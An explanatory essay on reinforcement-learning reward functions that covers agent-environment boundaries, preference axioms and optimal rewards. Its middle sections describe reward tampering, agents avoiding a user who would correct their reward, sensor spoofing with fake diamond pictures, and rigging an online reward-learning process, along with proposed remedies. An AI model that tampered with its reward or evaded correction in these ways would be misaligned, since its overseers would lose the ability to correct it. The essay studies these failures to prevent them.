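A policy that chooses actions based on s and h is also a policy based on x. It leads to the same events, with the same probabilities and rewards, under either description, so its expected return is the same. The best policy is therefore the same too. The animal by the berry bush does best to alternate between eating and resting. With a discount factor of 0.9, being hungry is worth 1 + 0.9 × (the value of being full), and being full is worth 0.9 × (the value of being hungry). These values are about 5.26 and 4.74, whether we treat hunger as part of the animal or part of its environment.

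We can reverse the step by moving h, g and R from the environment to the agent. The agent's side must then receive whatever g and R depend on. If only ripe berries relieve hunger, the animal's body must be able to distinguish ripe berries from unripe ones.

The same method works for anything that affects the reward, because the state can include as much of the past as we like. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a modeller can treat drives whose importance varies with the situation as part of the state. But because the method works for nearly any goal, we can't learn much from it about a particular one. The standard framework can represent hunger, and we can still say that the hunger is the animal's own. The method also depends on the animal being unable to set its hunger at will. An agent that picks its own goals, like Gershman's, fits Sutton and Barto's rule less easily.

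In a dialogue on the AI Alignment Forum, Lang, Pope and Grietzer discuss a similar equivalence in training. Suppose a program earns reward only for winning a board game, but the other players cooperate only with friendly players, so nobody can win without being nice. Changing the reward to "win and be nice" would not change which games earn reward. Pope concludes that no sharp line separates the reward function from the environment. Grietzer replies that the line is still useful to programmers who want to try different combinations of the two.

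### What the choice still affects

Grietzer's point matters when the environment changes. If the program meets opponents who cooperate with anyone, it can win without being nice. "Win" and "win and be nice", which were equivalent before, then reward different behavior. Two descriptions that are equivalent for one combination of agent and environment may not be equivalent for another.

Separate descriptions are also easier to recombine. If each animal's description includes its drives, ten animals and ten forests need only twenty descriptions. If the drives are part of the environment, they need a hundred environments, one for each pair of animal and forest.

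**Comparing agents.** Suppose two programs have the same payoffs as the selfish and altruistic players in the money table, and each plays against a partner who always cooperates. The selfish program defects and gets $8, and the altruistic one cooperates and gets $7. If the test counts dollars, the altruistic program looks worse, although it chose correctly by its own reward. Comparing the programs' own rewards wouldn't show which did better either, because they are on different scales. To rank the programs, an examiner has to score them all by one measure, and putting the reward in the environment is one way to do that. An agent may still learn from a different reward, as long as the examiner doesn't use it for the score.

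A robot on the nine-square floor has nine possible positions. If the environment also includes the robot's body, with ten levels of hunger and five of thirst, it has 450 states. A learning program that treated those states as unrelated would have to learn the floor plan fifty times. Describing hunger and thirst separately, as part of the agent, makes it obvious that the floor plan stays the same whatever the body needs. Hunger and thirst still matter to the agent's decisions. By the berry bush, an animal with no memory that couldn't sense its own hunger could do no better in the long run than eat at random a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 1/8 per step instead of 1/2.

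**Theoretical guarantees.** Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that moving the boundary between agent and environment can change what a theorem guarantees even when the program stays the same. For example, programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image first, and we can count the shrinking as part of either the environment or the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but the value of the best policy from a given state may differ, and so may the guarantees that rely on it.

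Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and only one available action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The program can't tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 every time. If we treat this blurring as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the program predicts the average correctly. A standard theorem then guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. If we treat the blurring as part of the agent, there are two situations, and the program is wrong by 0.5 in each. The mean squared error is 0.25, and the same theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because the reward is never negative. Jiang moves the agent's perception, rather than its reward, across the boundary between agent and environment, but theorems about reward functions also have to assume some set of states.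 Jiang's remedy is a new analysis whose assumptions and guarantees don't depend on the boundary.

### Can an agent cheat if the reward is its own?

The boundary also reflects an assumption about what the agent can alter. The worry is that if the reward function belonged to the agent, the agent could set it to the maximum.

An agent doesn't control everything inside it, as hunger shows, and drawing the reward outside the agent doesn't protect the reward from tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent might use it to set its own score. The paper also recalls experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep.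 In both cases a standard diagram would put the reward in the environment. The designer has to meet the condition in Sutton and Barto's rule, and a real reward program may be running on the same computer as the agent.

Reward tampering means raising the reward signal by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. It differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. The robot that drops its parcel and goes to the door hasn't tampered with its reward, because the environment does give a reward of 1 for arriving without the parcel.

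Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings determine its reward:

reward = (diamond setting) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip one by standing on a particular square. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the settings start out wrong. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

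Suppose the settings start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, the world contains one diamond and two rocks, and only the reward at the last step counts. Here are three possible plans.

| Plan | Reward signal the agent will receive | Value by the starting settings | Value by the user's intended settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and push in both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user and push in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
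| Flip the diamond setting and push in everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An agent that values future reward signals will flip the setting, for a reward of 3. Everitt and colleagues explain why with a causal influence diagram, which represents decisions, rewards and other facts as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. In this case one path runs from the agent's action to the next settings, and from the settings to the reward. (Such a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.)

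Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a solution in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any of their own code. The agent should predict where each plan leads and judge the result by its current reward function. If Sₜ is the state at a future step t and Θₜ is the settings at that step, an ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Schmidhuber's agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the settings at step k, when it decides. The arrow from future settings to the reward the agent adds up is gone, and the agent can't change its present settings in time to affect the decision. Flipping the diamond setting is now worth 1 instead of 3, and pushing in the rocks is worth 2, so the agent leaves the settings alone.

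This answers the simplest form of the cheating objection. An agent can have its own reward function, and even be able to rewrite it, without having any reason to make it always give the maximum reward. Similarly, a game-theoretic player's preference for $8 over $7 gives her no reason to take a pill that would make her just as happy with $3.

### When the present reward is wrong

But Schmidhuber's agent also avoids the user, because a correction would turn a result worth 2 into one worth −1 by the agent's present settings. The diagram still has an indirect path in which the agent's action affects its next settings, those settings affect its next action, and that action affects a state that the agent judges by its present settings. So the agent has a reason to protect its reward function, even if the function contains mistakes.

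Everitt and colleagues describe a second version of the design that removes this path. The agent plans as if it would keep its present settings forever, even though it won't, so it has no reason to flip a setting or detour around the user. In their grid, it passes the user, who corrects the settings, and it then collects the diamond as intended. It wouldn't go out of its way to find the user, though. It can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then pulling them back out to make room for diamonds.

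Which version is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to a good reward function or about being unable to correct a bad one. Designers may sometimes make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action it will actually take next, may tend to protect their rewards. Q-learning, which assumes it will always take the action that now looks best, may tend to ignore future changes.

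Both versions also require a reward function that concerns the state of the world and not the future settings themselves. An agent that plans around future changes must also be unable to learn anything useful about the world from its settings. Otherwise it might change them just to see how the user reacts.

The reward function must also be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The money table shows what can happen if it isn't. Suppose a selfish player meets a partner who dislikes inequality, like the one in the earlier table, and who can read her reward function. If she stays selfish, the partner expects her to defect and defects too, so she gets $4. If she rewrites her reward to include half of her partner's dollars, cooperating becomes her dominant strategy, the partner also cooperates, and she gets $7. Since $7 is better than $4 under her current, selfish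 reward function, she has a good reason to replace it.

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function can still feed that function false information. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Without changing the reward function, it gets the most reward by covering its whole view with these pictures and then going to the goal area.

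As a remedy, Bill Hibbard suggested computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from what its camera shows. If the agent knows that it put the picture there, it won't believe that there is a diamond. But this can fail if the agent starts storing its beliefs differently. Suppose it records 90 per cent confidence in one state and 10 per cent in another as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training records the same beliefs as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

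All of these results concern agents that choose plans to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that a trained program need not work this way. Everitt and colleagues expect the problem to matter mainly for systems capable enough to find such opportunities.

### Learning the reward along the way

Many designers would rather have the agent learn a reward function from people than write one themselves. If the agent learns while it acts, it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is easy, so the child will get a reward of 10 if that is the goal, and only 1 if the goal is to be a doctor.

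Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child can then choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning riggable.

Now suppose the parents always agree and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Whichever parent the child asks, the answer reveals something already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable.

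A process can also be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the result towards banking on average. But in some families the parents would give different answers, so the child's choice of whom to ask still influences the result.

To define these terms, let h be everything that has happened by the end, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process then gives to the reward function R. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it will arrive at, weighted by these probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule P(R | μ), which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

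P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's experience then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but being unriggable is not enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. It normally gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that its reward will favour white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The program will still reverse the rewards, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

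A riggable process can even lead an agent to make a choice that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal in the example of the child whose parents disagree. The child still asks her, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 that follows from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have given a reward of 10 instead of 9 by the banker's reward, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

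They also ran experiments on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The agent starts one step from the father and two from the mother. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the right goal is the one the mother would name. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

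| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the right goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

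In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer it would dislike. If it doesn't ask, it treats both goals as equally likely, so it values the money at half of 10. In the third, Armstrong and colleagues count the mother's answer as correct, so the agent that asks the father often ends up with the wrong goal.

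They explain the counterfactual design with an envelope. If we tell an agent to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If we tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that goal itself. But if we tell it to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour had we never switched it on, writing in the envelope no longer helps.

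An uninfluenceable process satisfies a version of Sutton and Barto's rule. The agent may store its goal internally and revise it as it learns, but it cannot control the facts that determine the goal.

That protection has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent eager to learn what its user wants might interrogate the user by force. If its assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made in the imagined situation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns its goal by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody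 will ever change that process, so it has no reason to resist if the user decides to replace the process.

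## What must a preference be like before it can be written as a reward?

Game theorists derive payoffs from a player's preferences. A reward function is harder to derive because it must give each step its own number, and the totals must match the preferences over whole courses of events.

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, numerical rewards can express "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If both are right, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which preferences make the hypothesis true, rather than confirming or refuting it.

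### Preferences over histories

A history here is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a transition is one observation together with the action that follows it. An agent with subjective goals has preferences over its own histories and over gambles between them, and it can compute its reward from what it observes. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer and concern the designer's observations, which may include things the agent can't see. The designer sends the agent its reward from outside.

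Neither kind of goal refers to the environment, so the robot on the nine-square floor could have preferences even between histories that the walls make impossible. The floor plan and the robot's policy only determine how likely each history is, so at each step a policy gives a gamble over the histories so far. The robot prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, it always prefers the first policy's gamble to the second's.

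The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to gambles over histories much as they do to gambles over money. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be as good as the one in between (continuity). The condition about swapping prizes becomes independence, which requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

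A preference that satisfies all four has a utility u for every history, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. This already gives us a reward of a kind. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let the reward for a transition t after a history h be the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel and leave the utility of the whole history.

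However, the same transition may earn different rewards after different histories. Suppose two people play the money table repeatedly, and one wants only to end up with the same total as her partner. Her utility is minus the gap between their totals. Each round, including both players' moves, counts as one transition. If she defects alone in the first round, she gets $8 and her partner gets $3, so the reward is −5. But if she cooperated alone in the first round, defecting alone in the second closes the $5 gap, so the reward is +5. In general, a reward like this requires a complete memory of the past, which a real agent or designer may not have.

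### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. To guarantee that such a reward exists, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same transition t before two gambles, A and B, multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on A or B.

They express "strength" through gambles. For every A, B and t, the agent must be indifferent between

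[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B

and

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

If γ(t) is 1, these are two fair coin tosses. Both lead to A or B with equal chances, and they differ only in which one t delays. The agent must not care which. For any γ(t), replacing the gambles with their expected utilities and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The player who wants equal totals violates this axiom. On its own, a round of mutual defection is worth 0 to her and a round of lone defection is worth −5. If she cooperated alone in the round before, the history ending in mutual defection is worth −5 and the one ending in lone defection is worth 0. Her preference has reversed, so the factor would have to be −1.

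If the axiom does hold, let B be the empty history and call u(t) the reward r(t). For any history h, we get

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the Markov Reward Theorem. A preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist, and the reward is then unique up to multiplication by a positive number. (A version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accompanies the revised paper.)

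The discount can vary from one transition to the next. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant γ of 1 gives an undiscounted total, and a γ of 0 on a transition means that no later rewards count. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already shown that a preference that ignores the past may need a multiplier as well as a reward. A plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preference also satisfies an additivity axiom.

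### Building a reward from three answers

Suppose a can-collecting robot's preferences satisfy the five axioms, and it has two possible transitions. It sees a can and picks it up (c), or it sees a person in its way and waits (w). We set the utility of the empty history to 0 and the utility of a single can to 1. We can then find the remaining numbers from the robot's preferences about three gambles.

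| The robot is indifferent between | Therefore |
|---|---|
| One can for certain, or a 2/3 chance of two cans and otherwise nothing | u(c·c) = 1.5 |
| Nothing, or a 1/3 chance of one can and otherwise one wait | u(w) = −0.5 |
| Nothing, or a 1/2 chance of one can and otherwise two waits | u(w·w) = −1 |

The rewards are r(c) = 1 and r(w) = −0.5. For a transition that happens twice, the theorem says that u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so

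γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

This gives γ(c) = 0.5 and γ(w) = 1. Each can halves the importance of whatever follows it, while waiting makes no difference. (For a transition with a utility of 0, we would have to put it in front of something else to find its discount.)

These numbers determine the robot's preferences over histories of any length. Waiting and then collecting two cans is worth −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. Collecting two cans and then waiting is worth 1 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.5 × (−0.5)], about 1.38, so the robot prefers to wait last.

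*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how it combines with other rewards and which preference the result represents.

### When no reward fits the task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by David Abel and colleagues, describes tasks that Alice can't convey to Bob with any Markov reward. In one, Bob starts in the left of two rooms. Alice wants him to take action 2 there and action 1 in the right room, and she considers every other policy unacceptable. But action 2 keeps Bob in the left room, so he never reaches the right one. No reward can make Alice's policy better than "always take action 2", because the two policies produce identical behaviour. Bowling and colleagues point out that this "steady-state" example violates their assumption that preferences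 between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce, rather than any of the axioms.

In the "entailment" example, Bob alternates between two rooms whatever he does, and Alice wants him to use a different action in each. Let x₁ and x₂ be the discounted totals he earns from actions 1 and 2 in the left room, and y₁ and y₂ the same totals for the right room. To make both acceptable policies optimal, x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁ must both equal the highest possible value, M. Then (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂) = 2M. Neither sum in parentheses can exceed M, so both equal M, and using the same action in both rooms is also optimal.

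This task violates the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, putting the same transition in front of two histories may weaken or erase a preference between them, but it can't create or reverse one. Alice wants Bob to take action 2 in the right room if he took action 1 in the left, and action 1 if he took action 2, so her preference in the right room reverses depending on what he did before. A reward could express her wish if the state also recorded Bob's previous action.

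Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets couldn't be expressed by any reward, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given environment or shows that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will face. A reward derived from the five axioms doesn't have this problem, because the preference behind it is defined without reference to any environment.

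If a goal is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward can always express it. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the designer can give 1 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for any other. But this makes the hypothesis only trivially true, since the designer must already know what the agent should do.

### Goals with a constraint

Many designers want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within bounds. Bowling and colleagues show that such a preference can violate independence and continuity. Suppose a driverless taxi can take four routes, and its owner wants to maximise expected income while keeping expected safety at or above 0.

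| Route | Income | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin toss between RL and RR has an expected income of 0.5 and an expected safety of 0, so it is allowed. Taking LL for certain is not allowed, so the owner prefers the toss. Mixing the toss half and half with RR gives an expected income of 0.25 and an expected safety of 0.5. Mixing LL with RR in the same way gives an expected income of 0.5 and an expected safety of 0. Both mixtures are allowed, and the owner prefers the one with LL. This violates independence, which requires that mixing both options with RR leave her preference unchanged.

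For continuity, compare the same coin toss with a toss between LR and RR, which is allowed but earns nothing, and with LL, which is forbidden. Some mixture of the best and worst options should be exactly as good as the middle one. But any chance of LL, however small, pushes expected safety below 0, so every such mixture is forbidden. (The published example has RR as the worst option, but the table makes RR safe. LL gives the intended result.)

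Hamidi and Deacon take this as evidence that a single reward can't represent an animal's needs. They add that a constrained goal may require random behaviour, such as foraging half the time. The taxi's best plan, for example, is to toss a coin between LL and RR. A single reward, however, always has a best policy that involves no randomness.

But this kind of constraint has odd consequences. Suppose the taxi must take RR if a coin lands heads, but can choose if it lands tails. After tails, the owner wants the taxi to take LL, because the safe trip after heads would have balanced the risk. If the taxi had been free to choose all along, she would have forbidden LL. So what the taxi should do depends on something that didn't happen. Bowling and colleagues think this is much harder to accept than a failure of independence.

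The oddity comes from applying the limit to an average over possible histories, when a lethal limit applies to the animal's actual life. An animal that dies collects no more reward, which we can express by setting the discount to 0 at death. Hamidi and Deacon's argument therefore works for an animal with a limit on its average risk, but having to stay alive doesn't by itself rule out a single reward.

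### Aversion to variance, and what the designer can see

An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. Its designer scores a policy by the average total minus three times its variance. Always taking the 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so it scores higher, at 1. But if the second observation doesn't show the first number, a Markov reward must assign each action the same value whichever number came first, so it can't favour taking the opposite.

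Bowling and colleagues trace this to the fifth axiom and repair it with objective goals. The designer's observations can include the first reward, even if the agent's current observation doesn't. She can then give a reward of 1 for the opposite action and 0 for the other. The agent still has to remember the first reward to act on it.

This produces the right policy here but doesn't turn the designer's whole preference into a reward. She prefers a guaranteed total of 2 to a guaranteed total of 1, yet prefers a guaranteed 1 to a fair coin toss between 1 and 2. That preference violates independence, and seeing more won't remove the violation.

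The repair works fully for goals that satisfy the first four axioms. For example, suppose she instead wants to minimise the expected squared distance between the total and 1. If she keeps a running total, she can reward each step by how much it reduces that squared distance. Taking the second 1 then earns +1 after a 0 and −1 after a 1.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea into a general method. They add a "stock" to the state to track past rewards, adjusted for discounting. An agent that sees the stock doesn't need to remember its whole history to pursue goals such as staying near a target or avoiding the worst outcomes. They trained one agent to finish Pong with any score they requested within a range.

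Their method requires "indifference to mixtures": if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. The designer who penalises variance fails this test too. A plan that yields 2 from one starting point and 1 from another is at least as good, from each of them, as a plan that always yields 1. But when a coin toss picks the starting point, the first plan's yield varies, and the penalty for variance can make it the worse plan.

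Changing the reward does little to make an agent cautious unless the agent also gets extra observations. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a designer who prefers a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists would model this preference by applying a curve to the totals, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward on the same states can reproduce the effect of that curve for every conceivable history. Any reward that keeps all histories in the same order can only rescale the totals or shift them by a constant.

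Some goals depend on facts that a history of events doesn't contain. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting point. In a known environment, a designer can identify the places from which the agent can't return and penalise entering them. But the same history could occur in another environment where the agent can return, so no single reward expresses the goal in every environment.

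*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) deals with a related difficulty, which arises when preferences depend on what would have happened under a different choice. For example, a doctor may judge a patient's death to be worse if another treatment would have saved the patient. Such preferences can seem to violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if outcomes include only what happened, but they satisfy the axioms once each outcome also includes what would have happened.

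### Incomplete preferences and several rewards

Some real goals may not be complete. Indifference is a judgement that two things are equally good, and a person torn between justice and mercy may not have made that judgement. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* observes, accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals with incomparable parts.

Hamidi and Deacon see the same incomparability between grass and grasshoppers. But a grasshopper chooses where to jump, not whether to be a grasshopper or grass, and its preferences about where to jump might be complete.

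A taxi designer, for example, may have no view about how many minutes saved would justify a slightly higher risk of an accident. If she writes a single reward anyway, it will contain an exchange rate between time and risk that she never endorsed.

She could use several rewards instead. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room task, for example, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2. A policy is acceptable if both totals are at least 1 over one visit to each room.

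But the designer still needs a rule for choosing between policies when the rewards conflict. Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's full ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to ranking them by a weighted sum of the rewards. Apart from special cases, this excludes giving one reward absolute priority, maximising whichever reward is lowest, and counting how many rewards reach a threshold. Some of these goals have their own learning algorithms, so the designer can pursue them without combining the rewards into one, but she can't assume that methods built for a single reward will work.

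### Other ways to combine rewards

Another option is to keep one reward per step but combine the rewards in some way other than adding them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with other functions, including the maximum, the minimum and the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment returns relative to their variability. For instance, a chemist searching for a drug may care only about the best compound found. She would prefer results of 0, 7 and 0 to results of 3, 3 and 3, although the second set has the larger sum.

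The method works because an agent can update functions such as the discounted maximum and the average one step at a time. The discounted maximum is the larger of the first reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rest. To update the average, the agent keeps a count and a sum of the rewards. Standard learning algorithms can then use these updates in place of their usual one.

If the chemist's utility is her best result so far, her goal satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. After a result of 5, she doesn't care whether the next is 3 or 4, which would require a discount of 0, but she still cares whether it is 3 or 8. Adding the best result so far to the state would also solve this, but Tang and colleagues' approach has the advantage of leaving the states and the reward function unchanged.

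Other recent work changes the axioms. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the past but keeps a form of dynamic consistency. This means that if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, it must be at least as good now.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness that comes from the environment. Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its own choices random. Such an agent may prefer a coin toss between two equally rewarding actions to either action alone, which would violate independence if the coin toss counted as an ordinary gamble. With independence restricted this way, the bonus follows from the axioms. Whether such an agent satisfies independence depends on whether we count its own coin toss as part of the environment.

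## Why give an agent a reward that differs from what its designer wants?

Even if a designer's preferences satisfy all the axioms and she has written them down as a reward without mistakes, she may get more of what she wants by giving her agent a different reward. This is because agents often fail to find the best policy for their reward, and the designer cares about what the agent actually does.

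### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat the choice of a reward as a search. They had evolution in mind, so they call the designer's objective "fitness", a function F that assigns a number to an agent's whole history.

The search needs an agent with a particular learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, and a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face. To score a candidate r, draw an environment, let the agent live out its lifetime there while it learns from r, and compute the fitness of the resulting history h. Repeat this many times and take the average. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average:

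r* = arg max E[F(h)].

Within the search over rewards, each agent also learns during its own life. It can learn facts about its particular environment, such as where the water is. The search can only capture what the environments have in common, such as that water is worth finding.

In a longer account of the framework, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than a reward that just gives the agent fitness as it earns it, as long as that reward is among the candidates. This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why another reward would do better.

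### Thirst without fitness

In Singh, Lewis and Barto's main experiment, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid where barriers with gaps in them form four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners change only between lifetimes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

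The agent uses Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.99, and lives for 75,000 steps. For each action in each state, it keeps an estimate of the discounted reward to come and adjusts that estimate as it goes. The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers between −1 and 1 defined each of them. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations. This one produced the most fitness:

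| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It contains a thirst penalty of 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05. Fitness peaked at about this penalty, and every reward that beat the best "fitness-based" reward penalised thirst. (A fitness-based reward has one value for steps without hunger and another for all other steps, so its thirst penalty is 0.)

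Under a fitness-based reward, the agent gets nothing for drinking. It is rewarded only if it then reaches the food before its thirst returns and eats. The nearest corners are at least five moves apart, so even an agent that walks straight to the food will still be able to eat when it arrives at most 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). One that hasn't learned the way will usually arrive too late. Q-learning also passes value back along a route only one step at a time, so the agent may make many trips before it learns that drinking is worthwhile. With the thirst penalty, its reward improves as soon as it drinks, so it can learn to find water before it learns that drinking lets it eat.

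The penalty must also be small. Under some candidate rewards, the agent was thirsty far less often than under the best reward, but those rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

The negative rewards for hunger probably help too. Q-learning's estimates start close to 0 in this experiment, so if ordinary steps give a slightly negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. A reward that is positive for steps without hunger and 0 otherwise can't have this effect, and even the best reward of that kind did very badly.

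A second experiment used boxes that could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for a closed one, so the agent practised opening boxes while they were empty and was ready when the food appeared. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent could only start learning that opening boxes leads to food once the food appeared.

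### Making up for an agent's limits

For a simpler case, suppose a program plays the game in the money table ten times against a partner who cooperates in the first round and then copies the program's previous move. The designer wants the program to earn as many dollars as possible, but the program considers only the current round. If its reward is its own dollars, it always defects and earns $8 in the first round and $4 in each of the other nine, for a total of $44. If its reward also includes half of its partner's dollars, it always cooperates and earns $7 in each round, for a total of $70.

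A program that could look just two rounds ahead would not need the altruistic reward. If its reward were its own earnings, it would cooperate nine times, defect in the last round and earn $71. With the altruistic reward, it would earn a dollar less.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that, in general, a separate internal reward helps because the agent is bounded. It may be unable to plan far enough ahead, its observations may leave something out, or its model of the world may be wrong. An unbounded agent given the designer's own reward would do as well by that reward as any agent could, so no other reward could improve on it.

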